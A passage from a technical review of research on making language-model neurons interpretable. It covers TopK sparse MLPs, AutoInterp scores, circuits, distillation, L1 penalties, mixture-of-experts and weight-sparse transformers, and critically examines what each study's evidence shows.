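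TopK tends to produce dead neurons because a neuron that never reaches the top K receives no gradient, so it can't improve. Giving rarely active neurons new random weights every 1,000 steps still left some dead. The model with 16,384 neurons per layer and K = 8 had the largest share of dead neurons, but it still had about 12,600 live ones per layer, compared with about 7,900 in the model half as wide. Korznikov and colleagues chose the narrower one, with 8,192 neurons per layer and K = 8, as their main model because so few of its neurons were dead.

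### Scoring the neurons

The neurons were scored with an automated test called AutoInterp. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, describes what the passages that most strongly activate a neuron have in common. It then uses only that description to classify 20 new passages, ten that activate the neuron and ten that don't. The neuron's score is the share of passages classified correctly, and guessing would give 0.5. Each model's score is the average over 100 of its neurons, chosen at random.

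| Model | Neurons per layer | AutoInterp score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrow | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse, K = 8 | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

The comparison at equal loss shows how much easier the neurons become to describe when the model's predictions get no worse. It doesn't separate the effect of TopK from the effect of width, because the sparse model also has eight times as many neurons. Models of equal width differ only in TopK, and the gap between them is 0.20, more than five standard errors, so TopK accounts for most of the improvement. The difference of 0.06 between the two wider dense models is small enough to be chance.

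Korznikov and colleagues describe the gain at equal loss as 43%, measured from a score of zero. Guessing would score 0.5, and the sparse model's margin above that is about three and a half times the comparison model's.

Only one of the scored models used TopK, so the results don't show whether TopK also needs a wide layer to produce such neurons, or how the scores change with K.

### What a score of 0.866 allows

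AutoInterp tests whether a description predicts a neuron's activity, which isn't quite the same as testing whether the neuron has one meaning. If the description correctly rejects all the silent passages and fits a share s of the active ones, the score is

0.5 + s/2

By this formula, the sparse model's descriptions fit about 73% of the active passages, compared with 21% for the dense model with the same loss. A neuron with one meaning in 80% of its test passages and an unrelated meaning in the other 20% would score 0.9 if its description mentioned only the first meaning, and could score 1 if it mentioned both.

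The score also depends on how the test chooses active passages, which it draws in proportion to activation strength. In the earlier example, a neuron fires at strength 10 on a hundred tokens in academic citations and at strength 2 on nine hundred unrelated tokens. About 36% of its active test passages would come from citations, so the description "academic citations" would score 0.68. If every active token were equally likely to be chosen, the description would score 0.55.

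Passages where a neuron does not fire seem to be an easy test of its description when the neuron fires on only one token in a thousand. For example, neuron 222 in the second layer responds to the word "in" when a character notices something nearby, as in "a bright light in the sky". The description "the word 'in'" is much too broad, but it would rarely be wrong about the silent passages if they are a random sample.

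These weaknesses affect the dense models too, so they don't explain the gap, but they mean that 0.866 isn't the share of neurons with a single meaning. The intervals reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of neurons within each trained model, and another random seed might give somewhat different scores.

Korznikov and colleagues also examined 20 random neurons by hand, four from each layer, and found a specific concept for each. One responds to planning verbs such as "brainstorm" and "discuss", another to loud noises, and a third to characters throwing things. Finding a concept for all 20 would be plausible even if only about 86% of all neurons had one. They didn't do the same for a dense model.

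Even in the sparse model, a neuron's weak activations don't always match its main meaning. The published examples include activations at about half and a tenth of each neuron's maximum. Neuron 3125 in the third layer responds to the moral at the end of a story, most strongly to "lesson" in phrases such as "learned a hard lesson". Its weak examples are closely related, such as "Benny learned that". Neuron 3501 in the fourth layer fires most strongly on the colon or dash before a surprise, as in "they saw something beautiful: a rainbow", but one of its weak examples comes from a passage about a boy who regrets throwing away a telephone.

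These neurons also vary greatly in how often they fire. Neuron 3501 fires on 0.45% of tokens, while one in the last layer that responds to "made sure" fires on about 0.01%. The average for the layer is about 0.1%.

### How many neurons a prediction needs

Korznikov and colleagues next looked for circuits, small groups of neurons that account for a particular prediction. In their main example, the model gives "eat" a 98% probability of following "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". They ranked neurons by their effect on that probability and searched for a good combination by adding neurons one at a time.

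Two measurements show how well a circuit explains the prediction. Faithfulness is the probability of "eat" when every neuron outside the circuit is set to zero, divided by its original probability. Completeness is the same ratio when the circuit's own neurons are set to zero, so lower is better. A circuit of 11 neurons had a faithfulness of about 0.95 and a completeness of 0.2. Setting 11 random neurons to zero instead left the probability almost unchanged.

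The circuit is readable. Neurons in the first layer respond to "for", "something" and "to". Other neurons in the first two layers respond to a character's name and to hunger, and later neurons make "eat" more likely. When the team set the hunger neuron to minus five times its normal activation, "eat", "eating" and "ate" became much less likely, while unrelated verbs such as "spin" became more likely.

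Over 16 prompts, including this one, the median circuit needed 12 neurons to reach a faithfulness of 0.95. One prompt didn't reach 0.95 even with 50 neurons, and the other 15 needed between 3 and 49. Some predictions can also be produced by neurons outside the circuit. For the prompt that ends in "mirror", three neurons were enough to reproduce the prediction, but setting those three to zero left 91% of the original probability.

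These circuits are small compared with the model's roughly 41,000 neurons, but TopK allows at most 40 to be active on any one token. The team also chose prompts on which the model was at least 80% confident, and they report no circuits for a dense model. The results therefore don't show how much TopK reduced the size of circuits. A small circuit also doesn't show that its neurons each have one meaning, since only one of a neuron's several meanings may be relevant to a given prompt.

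### The cost in width

Across the grid of models, the loss fell as layers became wider and as K increased. Korznikov and colleagues summarize the pattern with a fitted formula:

loss = 1.696 · M^−0.038 · K^−0.015

Here M is the width as a multiple of the residual stream. Reducing K from 64 to 8 multiplies the predicted loss by 8^0.015, an increase of about 3%. Doubling the width lowers the loss by about 2.6%. To cancel the effect of the smaller K, the width must grow by a factor of 8^(0.015/0.038), or about 2.3.

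The formula fits the overall pattern well (R² = 0.944), but its errors matter when the effects are this small. For the main model, it predicts a loss of 1.44, but the measured loss is 1.466. That error is more than half the size of the predicted effect of reducing K from 64 to 8.

It's also unclear how dense models enter the formula, because K isn't defined for them. Korznikov and colleagues say the fit covers all 35 models, but they don't give the K they used for the seven dense ones. It could be the width of the layer or the average number of active neurons.

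At least part of their analysis seems to have left out the dense models. Before fitting the formula, they arranged the losses in a table by width and K and found that a single multiplicative pattern, with a singular value of 7.91, explained nearly all of it. In such a table, the square of the singular value almost equals the sum of the squared losses. The typical loss would therefore be 1.34 if the table held 35 losses, or 1.49 if it held only the 28 from sparse models. The fitted formula gives about 1.50 for the sparse models, so the table probably had 28 entries, although the paper gives the number as 35.

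The estimate of 2.3 compares sparse models with one another, so leaving out the dense models wouldn't harm it. If the fit did include dense models, with values of K in the thousands, they would strongly influence the exponent. Either way, 2.3 doesn't measure how much larger a sparse model must be to match a dense one. The models of equal loss provide a more direct comparison. A model with 1,024 neurons per layer and no TopK did as well as one with 8,192 and K = 8, so the sparse model needed eight times the width and therefore eight times as many MLP weights.

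Sparsity saves some computation because the layer adds up only eight value vectors per token. But it must still compare the input with all 8,192 keys to find the eight best matches. Without a faster way to find them, the computation in the first half of the MLP increases eightfold.

### Squeezing 8,192 neurons into 1,024

Korznikov and colleagues also used the trained sparse model to study how polysemantic neurons arise. They distilled its third MLP layer, the teacher, which has 8,192 neurons, into a dense student layer of 1,024 neurons. The student had no TopK, and they trained it only to minimize the squared error between its outputs and the teacher's on the same inputs. It reproduced the teacher fairly well, with an error of about 8% of the size of the teacher's output.

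To see where each teacher neuron ended up, the researchers averaged every student neuron's activation over the tokens on which the teacher neuron was active, then scaled these averages to add up to 1. For a typical teacher neuron, about 20 student neurons accounted for 80% of the total. In the other direction, each student neuron drew 80% of its total from about 150 teacher neurons.

The second number follows largely from the first. If each of 8,192 teacher neurons links to 20 student neurons, there are 163,840 links, an average of 160 for each of the 1,024 student neurons. The first number is more informative because 20 neurons are only 2% of the student layer. Each teacher neuron's activity was concentrated in those few neurons, and a random baseline didn't show this concentration.

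A student neuron that draws on 150 teacher neurons may have fewer than 150 meanings. Some of the teacher neurons probably have related meanings, and others may be linked to the student neuron only because they often fire together with a neuron it does represent. But at least some of the mixing is between unrelated meanings. For example, the four teacher neurons with the most influence on student neuron 310 promote body parts after "own", verbs after "they", "again" or "in" after "together", and expressions of time after "upon".

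The weights support the same conclusion. Korznikov and colleagues averaged the weights of the teacher neurons linked to each student neuron, counting strongly linked neurons more, and compared this average with the student neuron's own weights. The cosine similarity (1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones) was typically about 0.60, compared with 0.15 when they shuffled the links. A polysemantic neuron's weights are thus partly a mixture of the weights of the neurons it replaced.

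They also report that teacher neurons that often fire together map to similar sets of student neurons. The measurement would show this pattern anyway. If two teacher neurons always fired on the same tokens, averaging the student's activity over those tokens would give the same result for both, however the student represented them. The finding therefore need not conflict with Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, which suggest that features can share neurons with the least interference when they rarely occur together.

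The experiment shows that compressing a wide, sparse layer is enough to produce polysemantic neurons in a model of natural language, but not that a shortage of neurons is the only cause. The team distilled into only one width, so they didn't test whether a dense student with 8,192 neurons would keep the teacher's neurons separate. The AutoInterp scores give some reason to doubt that it would, since the dense language model with 8,192 neurons scored only 0.667. That model may have used its extra neurons to represent more features, or training may not have favored keeping features on separate neurons. The second possibility occurred in Jermyn and colleagues' toy networks, some of which ended up polysemantic despite having twice as many neurons as features.

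### L1 and TopK in language models

An L1 penalty is another way to make neurons fire rarely. The most direct comparison with TopK in a language model comes from *Training for Interpretability*, a Substack essay. Its author trained six-layer models with about 30 million parameters on TinyStories, and measured polysemanticity by how evenly each neuron's activity was spread over categories of context. The table gives the results for the weaker of two L1 penalties and the stricter of two TopK limits.

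| Training method | Neurons active per input | Perplexity | Change in polysemanticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | about 85% | 19.8 | – |
| L1 penalty | about 60% | about 22.8 | about 5% lower |
| TopK | 10% | about 20.5 | about 30% lower |

Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, so lower is better. The essay concludes that TopK is better on both counts and suggests that L1 mostly weakens neurons' activations instead of making the neurons more specialized. That explanation is plausible because shrinking all activations equally lowers an L1 penalty but leaves the same neurons in the top K.

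The L1 model had six times as many active neurons as the TopK model, so any difference between them could come from the method or from the amount of sparsity. The polysemanticity result is also hard to interpret because about 35% of the TopK model's neurons never fired on the validation data, and the essay doesn't explain how its average treats them. If these dead neurons count as having no polysemanticity, they could lower the average by about 35% without any change in the live ones.

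The author also rated 20 neurons from each model by hand and found nine of the TopK neurons (45%) monosemantic, compared with five of the ordinary ones (25%). With so few neurons, the difference could easily be due to chance. Each result comes from a single training run, and a perplexity of 19.8 is very high for TinyStories. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (Ferrao, Mikaelson and colleagues, 2025) reports 5.73 for an ordinary model with a tenth as many parameters. Differences in tokenization could explain some of the gap, but the essay's models may also have trained poorly. These results are too weak to establish that TopK is better.

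The essay gives stronger evidence that making neurons less alike doesn't make them monosemantic. A separate penalty reduced the correlation between neurons by about 40%, but their polysemanticity rose by about 15%. Two neurons can respond to completely different inputs while each responds to a mixture of unrelated ones.

The author also trained sparse autoencoders on the models' activations. For the TopK model, the autoencoder used fewer units but reconstructed the activations less accurately, which the author takes as a sign that the neurons' features may still be entangled. Korznikov and colleagues found that an autoencoder can do badly on a TopK layer even when the layer's output is an exact sparse sum, which suggests another explanation. They trained an autoencoder on the output of a TopK layer, with as many units as the layer had neurons and the same K. The layer's own value vectors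 were a perfect sparse solution, but the average cosine similarity between each value vector and its closest match in the autoencoder was only 0.465. A transcoder, which learns the layer's map from input to output, reached 0.709.

### Stronger evidence on L1

An L1 penalty can hurt performance less than the Substack essay suggests. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) used a mild L1 penalty to make more than 99% of MLP activations zero, with little effect on performance on downstream tests. Their models had up to billions of parameters and used gated MLPs with ReLU on the gate. In a layer of 8,192 neurons, that level of sparsity would leave fewer than 82 active on an average token.

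They aimed to make models faster and smaller in memory, so their result is about how sparsity affects performance, not what neurons mean. With L1, the number of active neurons varied widely and was often orders of magnitude above the average on some tokens, while TopK sets a firm limit for every token. If some text involves more features than other text, this variation may be an advantage of L1, because a fixed K would force the network to leave some features out.

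Roy, Misra and Singh (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification*, compared TopK and L1 over three random seeds, but in sparse autoencoders attached to image models. On simple grayscale shapes, 34% of units were dead with TopK and 42% with L1. On more complex color images, 63% were dead with TopK and 91% with L1. The paper's counts of specialized units are less reliable. For the grayscale images, one table gives 1,188 such units with TopK and another gives 328, compared with 479 for L1, so which method looks better depends on the table. Roy and colleagues conclude that strong sparsity inherently causes a loss of interpretable units, but the Sparse Transformer's high scores are a reason not to extend that conclusion to language models.

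None of these studies compares L1 and TopK at the same level of activity in a language model and then tests what the neurons mean. TopK has better evidence for interpretable neurons, but mainly because none of the studies tested L1 as carefully.

### TopK outside children's stories

In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) tested TopK on more varied text. They trained models of 8 to 24 layers on about 20 billion tokens of educational web pages. They applied TopK to the hidden state that each layer passes on, rather than to the MLP's neurons. Only 64 of the hidden state's 1,024 or 2,048 entries could be active, except in the last two layers, which stayed dense. They introduced this limit gradually over the first fifth of training.

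The entries became more selective. The team used entropy to measure how widely each entry's activity was spread over the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary. The entropy was 6 to 7 in the sparse layers and about 8 to 9.5 in most layers of the ordinary models. If the logarithms are natural, this is equivalent to an even spread over about 400 to 1,100 tokens instead of about 3,000 to 13,000. Some of the drop is automatic, because TopK sets weak activations to zero, which removes many tokens from the count.

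Changing single entries gave more direct evidence. One entry responded to "work" in nearly every layer. When the team raised its activation, a story that began "Once upon a time" turned into text about a power plant and a challenging project. Raising the entry for numbers also had the intended effect, but the text became an incoherent string of number words.

Performance fell more than in the Sparse Transformer. In 24-layer models with 2,048 entries, perplexity rose from 9.33 to 11.63. Accuracy fell from 64% to 33% on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and from 37% to 28% on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage. The HellaSwag score is close to the 25% expected from guessing. These results don't support Takahashi and colleagues' claim that performance on other tests didn't materially suffer. These models limit the information that passes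 between layers, which is much harsher than limiting neurons inside an MLP, so the declines don't predict how much performance the Sparse Transformer's design would lose on web text. They do show that good results on TinyStories may not carry over.

Ferrao and colleagues tried a milder restriction that applies only during training. Their small TinyStories models made two predictions for each token, one with every neuron and attention unit available and one with only a few, and were trained to make both accurate. They scored the neurons in only one of these models, using the correlation between a neuron's real activity and the activity that a language model predicts from a description of that neuron. The average score was 0.46, compared with 0.41 for an ordinary model. These scores can't be compared directly with AutoInterp accuracy.

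That gain is modest, and perplexity rose from 5.73 to between 6.47 and 6.97. A temporary limit may work less well because the model must also predict accurately with all its neurons active, so they can still have other meanings. The paper's subtitle, "More Interpretability, Less Sparsity", refers to a higher L1 norm. The paper describes this norm as a measure of activations in one place and of weights in another, so the increase isn't good evidence that the neurons became more active.

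### Whether eight neurons succeed where one failed

The Sparse Transformer trains on cross-entropy, the same loss that Bricken and colleagues blamed for polysemantic neurons. Their counterexample still holds, but it describes a layer with too few states to distinguish the features. A one-hot layer with 8,192 neurons activates one neuron per token, so it has only 8,192 choices. With eight active at a time, there are about 5 × 10²⁶ possible sets of active neurons, and features that appear together can each have their own neuron.

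The two results are therefore compatible. Unlike the counterexample, the Sparse Transformer has many neurons and can combine them, and it needs to represent only the limited content of children's stories. Nobody can say which of these differences mattered most, because Bricken and colleagues didn't report the width of their one-hot models. The scores also don't refute their narrower claim that no architecture would make a language model fully monosemantic, but they are evidence against dismissing sparse training as hopeless, at least for simple text.

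The grid stops at K = 8, so the fitted formula can't settle what would happen with one active neuron. If the formula held down to K = 1, the loss would rise by only about 3% from K = 8, and making the layers another 2.3 times wider would make up for it. But the loss could rise much faster once neurons can no longer combine. Training a model with 8,192 neurons and K = 1 on the same stories would test this directly. Finding out whether TopK needs wide layers would take less work, because Korznikov and colleagues have released all 35 models, including one with only 256 neurons per layer and K = 8.

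## Mixture-of-experts and weight-sparse language models

The Sparse Transformer has to check every neuron's key to find the eight it will use, so every extra neuron adds computation. Mixture-of-experts models avoid most of that computation by skipping whole groups of neurons. Weight-sparse models instead limit the connections between neurons, and only mildly limit how many neurons are active.

### When silent neurons cost nothing

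Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to help a model a lot if its number of neurons is fixed. But they pointed out that models are really limited by computation, measured by the number of additions and multiplications (floating-point operations, or FLOPs). In an ordinary MLP, limiting neurons and limiting computation are equivalent, because the layer computes every neuron on every token. They asked what would happen if a model computed only the neurons that fire.

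Take the earlier example of a neuron that serves four rare features and so fires on 0.4% of tokens. Four dedicated neurons would each fire on 0.1%, for the same total number of firings. In an ordinary layer, they would need four times as much computation as the shared neuron, but if inactive neurons needed none, they would need the same amount. They would need more only on tokens where two of the features appeared together, because two neurons would fire instead of one. The shared neuron would confuse the features on those same tokens.

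Superposition would then lose much of its advantage. Elhage and colleagues' preliminary comparisons of how much the loss fell per neuron firing suggested that superposition was less efficient than dedicated neurons, though it became equally efficient in the limit. They called the assumption that inactive neurons use no compute too optimistic. The argument also shows only that splitting a neuron would add little compute, not that training would split it. Jermyn and colleagues' toy networks had enough neurons for every feature, but some networks still became polysemantic, with the same loss as the others.

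### How experts approximate this

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces one MLP with several smaller ones, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The layer's output is

y = Σⱼ ωⱼ fⱼ(h)

where fⱼ is the j-th expert and ωⱼ is the weight the router gives it. The weight is zero for every expert the router doesn't pick, so the model can skip those experts entirely. If a layer has eight experts of 2,048 neurons and uses two per token, it has 16,384 neurons but computes only 4,096. Mathematically, it is one wide MLP in which whole blocks of neurons are set to zero.

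Elhage and colleagues give the example of neurons for German text, which needn't be computed on French text. Routing can also remove one of a neuron's meanings without changing its weights. If a neuron's key matches both Korean text and academic citations, but the router sends citations to other experts, the neuron affects the output only on Korean text. LayerNorm restored the weak activations that SoLU shrank, but the neuron's response to citations can't be restored, because the neuron is never computed on them.

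But once the router has picked an expert, the layer computes all of that expert's neurons, so the pressure for features to share neurons remains within each expert. A neuron in an expert for German might respond to both recipes and court rulings. With GELU, nearly every neuron in a chosen expert also has a nonzero activation, so in the example above, the average neuron would be active on about a quarter of all tokens, which is far from rare.

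Neurons in trained mixture-of-experts models seem to be less polysemantic than those in dense models. Herbst, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, found a significant difference in probing experiments and associate it with sparse routing. They propose interpreting whole experts instead of single neurons, arguing that an expert made mostly of single-concept neurons and used only on related tokens should carry out one recognizable task. This hypothesis is reasonable, but related tokens can still require many different computations.

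### MoE-X, which routes tokens to the quietest experts

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, tried to make the neurons inside each expert sparse as well. Their design, MoE-X, uses ReLU in the experts and picks the experts likely to have the fewest active neurons.

Counting the active neurons in every expert would require computing every neuron, so the router estimates the number. It treats the weights from each input entry to an expert's neurons as draws from a normal distribution, so the neurons' inputs are also normally distributed, with mean μ and standard deviation s. The expected share of active neurons is Φ(μ/s), the probability that an input is positive. For an expert with 2,048 neurons, μ/s = −1 gives about 325 active neurons and μ/s = −2 gives about 47, so the router ranks the second expert higher. The router's scores had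 a correlation stronger than −0.95 with the actual number of active neurons. Training also adjusts the experts through the router, which makes them even sparser.

With two of eight experts in use, about 4,091 neurons were active on average with GELU, 313 with ReLU and ordinary routing, and 166 with ReLU and the new router.

#### A test with known features

Yang and colleagues trained the models on written records of chess games, where the position on the board supplies a list of features to look for. There are 12 kinds of piece and 64 squares, which makes 768 properties such as "white knight on f3". The team measured two scores on the neurons of the sixth of eight layers:

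- Coverage takes each property and finds the neuron and activation threshold that detect it best. It averages the resulting F1 scores, which combine the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases detected.
- Reconstruction uses only neurons that, above some threshold, indicate a property with at least 95% precision. It measures how well these neurons together recover the whole board.

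Every model in the main comparison had the same number of active parameters. The dense models had 4,096 neurons in the layer. MoE-X and the Switch Transformer, a standard mixture-of-experts design, used two of eight experts with 2,048 neurons each. PEER, also in the comparison, has experts of one neuron each.

| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoE-X | 0.428 | 0.840 | 0.211 |
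| Switch | 0.424 | 0.734 | 0.212 |
| Dense, GELU | 0.356 | 0.608 | 0.213 |
| PEER | 0.323 | 0.426 | 0.214 |
| Dense, ReLU | 0.312 | 0.581 | 0.215 |
| Dense, SoLU | 0.306 | 0.343 | 0.216 |

MoE-X had the highest interpretability scores with no increase in loss. Switch scored almost the same on coverage, so nearly all of MoE-X's gain there came simply from using experts. Most of the remaining gain in reconstruction came from ReLU, which raised the Switch design's score from 0.734 to 0.829. The new router added another 0.011.

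In the dense model, by contrast, ReLU lowered both scores, so sparser activations didn't help at every width. Yang and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that sparser activations usually did help, especially in larger models, but that the sparsest models weren't always the most interpretable. They also tried an L1 penalty but dropped it because it was hard to tune and did little to reduce the number of active neurons.

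#### What the chess scores leave open

Coverage favours models with more neurons, because it is based on the best detector among all of them. MoE-X has 16,384 neurons in the layer and the dense model has 4,096. In the preliminary experiments, a dense layer widened to 8,192 neurons had a coverage of 0.53, higher than MoE-X's 0.428, though that layer also computes twice as many neurons per token.

A high reconstruction score shows that people can read the board from the neurons, which is useful, but it doesn't require each neuron to represent only one piece on one square. For example, a neuron that fired only in the starting position would indicate all 32 pieces with perfect precision.

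MoE-X also benefited from upcycling, which means its experts started with weights from a trained dense model. Yang and colleagues used this method because each expert otherwise trains on only about a quarter of the tokens. When they trained MoE-X from scratch, it scored 0.398 for coverage and 0.657 for reconstruction, while a dense model that trained for longer scored 0.377 and 0.674. MoE-X had a large advantage in reconstruction only with upcycling.

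*Incidental polysemanticity* proposed duplicating a polysemantic neuron and training the copies further, so that each could take over one meaning. Upcycling could have a similar effect, because it gives each expert a version of the same trained neurons and then sends the experts different tokens. Nobody has checked whether the copies divide up the original neuron's meanings.

#### Results on ordinary text

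For language, Yang and colleagues trained small and medium models on web pages. They used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to describe each of 1,000 random neurons and then to predict from the description which passages would activate it. They drew the active passages equally from each tenth of the neuron's activation range, so weak activations counted as much as strong ones. This is a harder test than the one Korznikov and colleagues used, which favoured strong activations. The small MoE-X did about as well as a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and the medium one did better.

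The effect of interpretability on loss is harder to judge here, because the comparison with GPT-2 wasn't at equal computation. The small MoE-X had a perplexity of 19.4 on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, compared with 22.8 for the small GPT-2, but it used 180 million parameters per token instead of 124 million. Compared with Switch models of the same size, MoE-X had a perplexity about 6% higher in the small version and 4% lower in the medium one, so greater interpretability didn't consistently come with worse perplexity.

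### Experts made of a single neuron

Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, came much closer to Elhage and colleagues' ideal by shrinking each expert to one neuron. A gating network picks the neurons, and the layer adds up

gᵢ (kᵢ · h) vᵢ

for each neuron i that it picks. Here kᵢ and vᵢ are the neuron's key and value, and gᵢ is its gating weight. The neurons are linear: there is no ReLU or GELU, and the only nonlinear step is the choice of neurons.

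The layer can find the highest-scoring neurons without scoring them one by one. In a grid of 100 rows and 100 columns, for example, the gating network scores each row and each column, and a neuron's score is the sum of its row and column scores, so 200 numbers determine the scores of all 10,000 neurons. The eight highest sums must come from the eight best rows and the eight best columns, so the layer only has to compare 64 candidates. Schug's language models have 16 such grids in each layer and pick eight neurons from each, so 128 neurons per layer are active on every token.

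In Schug's code, a model with about 4 billion parameters has 160,000 neurons per layer. Based on the layer sizes, choosing which neurons to use takes roughly 520,000 multiplications per token, and computing the chosen ones takes another 230,000. Computing all 160,000 would take 287 million. Silent neurons therefore add very little computation in this design, and most of the multiplications are for choosing neurons.

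Schug compared the design with an ordinary MLP, a gated MLP, a mixture of 16 larger experts, and PEER. He trained each at a range of model sizes with the same four compute budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. The linear neurons gave competitive perplexity at every budget, and Schug concludes that they improve on the other designs. In a separate test at the largest budget, they reached a perplexity of 18.2, while adding an activation function raised it to between 20.6 and 21.1. The budgets measure operations rather than time, and current hardware runs dense layers much more efficiently.

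This is good evidence for the computational part of Elhage and colleagues' argument, since a layer can have a huge number of neurons without needing more computation for the same performance. It isn't evidence that each neuron has a single meaning.

#### A study of sets of neurons

The interpretability study used a four-layer model trained on TinyStories and examined the whole set of neurons active on a token, together with their gating weights. Schug calls this set a feedforward circuit. Similar words tended to activate similar sets. The sets for different punctuation marks formed clusters, as did those for forms of "to be", and the sets for characters' names were close to those for pronouns. For the word "dog" in "big dog named Max", the nearest matches in other stories included the sets for "cat", "kitten" and "bunny". For "wore", even the nearest matches were distant and had no apparent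 connection to it.

Schug also tested whether these sets matter for facts such as "The turtle was slow". He ran the model on "The turtle was" but replaced the gating weights with those from a prompt about a different noun, then measured how far the prediction moved towards the other noun's adjective. It moved moderately, and most when he swapped the weights at the noun. So the choice of neurons carries some of the information the model uses to recall the adjective.

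None of this requires monosemantic neurons. In Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, a combination of polysemantic neurons could identify a feature, and the same could be true of these sets. A linear neuron can also easily represent two features, because its activation can be positive for one and negative for the other, which ReLU would prevent.

The chess results are another reason for caution. PEER also has one-neuron experts and uses the same grid method, and its neurons did worse than those of the dense GELU model on both measures. Yang and colleagues suspect the grid is the cause, because neurons in the same row or column share part of the score used to select them and so can't be chosen independently. Schug found that such neurons tend to be active together. His design differs from PEER in several ways, including having no activation function, so it might do better or worse on the chess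 test, but nobody has tried it.

### Removing connections instead of activations

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, by absolute value, and set the others to zero. The models started out dense and usually reached their final sparsity halfway through training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

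Limiting the number of nonzero weights reduces the benefit of sharing a neuron among features, much as letting neurons stay inactive without penalty does. Suppose a neuron serves four features, and for each one it reads two entries of the residual stream and writes to one. It needs 12 weights, the same total as four dedicated neurons with three weights each. The dedicated neurons would avoid interference between the features, so the shared neuron has no advantage unless the features can use some of the same connections. This assumes that extra neurons are available, so width matters here too. Gao and colleagues found that larger models with the same number of nonzero weights had lower loss and smaller circuits.

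The models also limited activity with a rule called AbsTopK. At each point where a layer reads, computes or writes, the rule kept the quarter of the values with the largest magnitudes and set the rest to zero. The Sparse Transformer is much stricter, keeping fewer than one neuron in a thousand.

#### Small circuits and some mixed units

Gao and colleagues measured interpretability by the size of circuits, where a circuit is the smallest part of the model they could find that does a given task. They wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string, and searched for each task's circuit while fixing everything outside it at its average activation. At equal training loss, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than the dense model's. Removing only the circuit from a sparse model badly damaged its performance on the task.

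The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and a second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the string. The main components have a total of 41 connections to the rest of the network, so most of their connections are not used for this task.

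The researchers used another circuit to predict a mistake. The model estimated how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. The researchers reasoned that a long list would dilute the average, and the model did close nested lists incorrectly when the lists were long. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

Small circuits don't guarantee that each unit has one meaning. Gao and colleagues checked some units on the full range of training text and found that some were exactly monosemantic but others were not. Concepts were still spread across several units that also had other functions, especially in more complex tasks, but this happened much less than in dense models. The researchers suggest that a little superposition may help the model, or that the layers may still be too narrow.

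*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* tested single weights rather than circuits. It found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained individually, far more than in dense models. This supports the claim that weight sparsity makes connections easier to interpret, though an explainable weight may still take part in several circuits.

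Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors are built to multiply large, regular blocks of numbers, so scattered nonzero weights waste most of their capacity. The researchers don't expect such models to match the most capable ones. As a partial workaround, they trained sparse models alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps between the two. When they changed the sparse model's unit for the type of quotation mark and mapped the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark.

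### Separating the two kinds of sparsity

These models have both sparse weights and sparse activations, so their small circuits can't be credited entirely to either one. Gao and colleagues varied the limit on activations while keeping the number of nonzero weights and the model size fixed. Some activation sparsity improved the tradeoff between loss and circuit size, but too much made it worse. Activation sparsity therefore has an effect of its own in models whose weights are already sparse.

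Gao and colleagues don't describe a model with sparse activations and dense weights, which would show what activation sparsity does alone. Making the weights sparser also made activations in the residual stream sparser, even with the same activation limit. They add that sparse weights allowed more units to be active before features became polysemantic. If that is right, a model with few connections may not need its neurons to fire as rarely to stay monosemantic.

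The Sparse Transformer has sparse activations and dense weights, but it was trained on different text and evaluated with a different test. Separating the effects of activation sparsity and weight sparsity would require four models trained on the same data, one for each combination of the two, and a test of single neurons as well as circuits.

### The three designs side by side

| | MoE-X | Schug's linear neurons | Weight-sparse models |
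|---|---|---|---|
| What is sparse | Experts, and neurons within them | Single neurons | Weights, with a mild limit on activations |
| Neurons for each active one | About 100 | About 1,250 in the 4-billion-parameter model | 4 |
| How researchers measured meaning | Chess properties, and descriptions tested on text | Similarity and swapping of whole sets of neurons | Circuit size on 20 tasks, and inspection of some units |
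| Cost | No clear loss in performance at equal active parameters | Competitive at equal FLOPs | 100 to 1,000 times the computation |

The ratio of total to active neurons is a poor guide to how well researchers understand the neurons. Schug's models have the highest ratio by far, about the same as the Sparse Transformer's 1,024, but there is no test of what their single neurons mean. The weight-sparse models have the lowest ratio, yet contain some of the most thoroughly explained units. Each team used a different measure, so the results can't be used to rank the designs. Applying the description test to single neurons in all three would be a start, if it sampled weak activations as well as strong ones.

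## Ordinary language models whose neurons already fire rarely

Most of the models covered so far used a penalty, a hard limit or a router to make neurons fire rarely. Some ordinary transformers become sparse without any of these, so they can help show whether rare firing is enough to give a neuron a single meaning. The evidence suggests that rare firing isn't enough. Researchers can still learn a lot from the strongest activations in ordinary models, but the weaker ones also contribute to the model's computation.

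### Sparsity that nobody trained for

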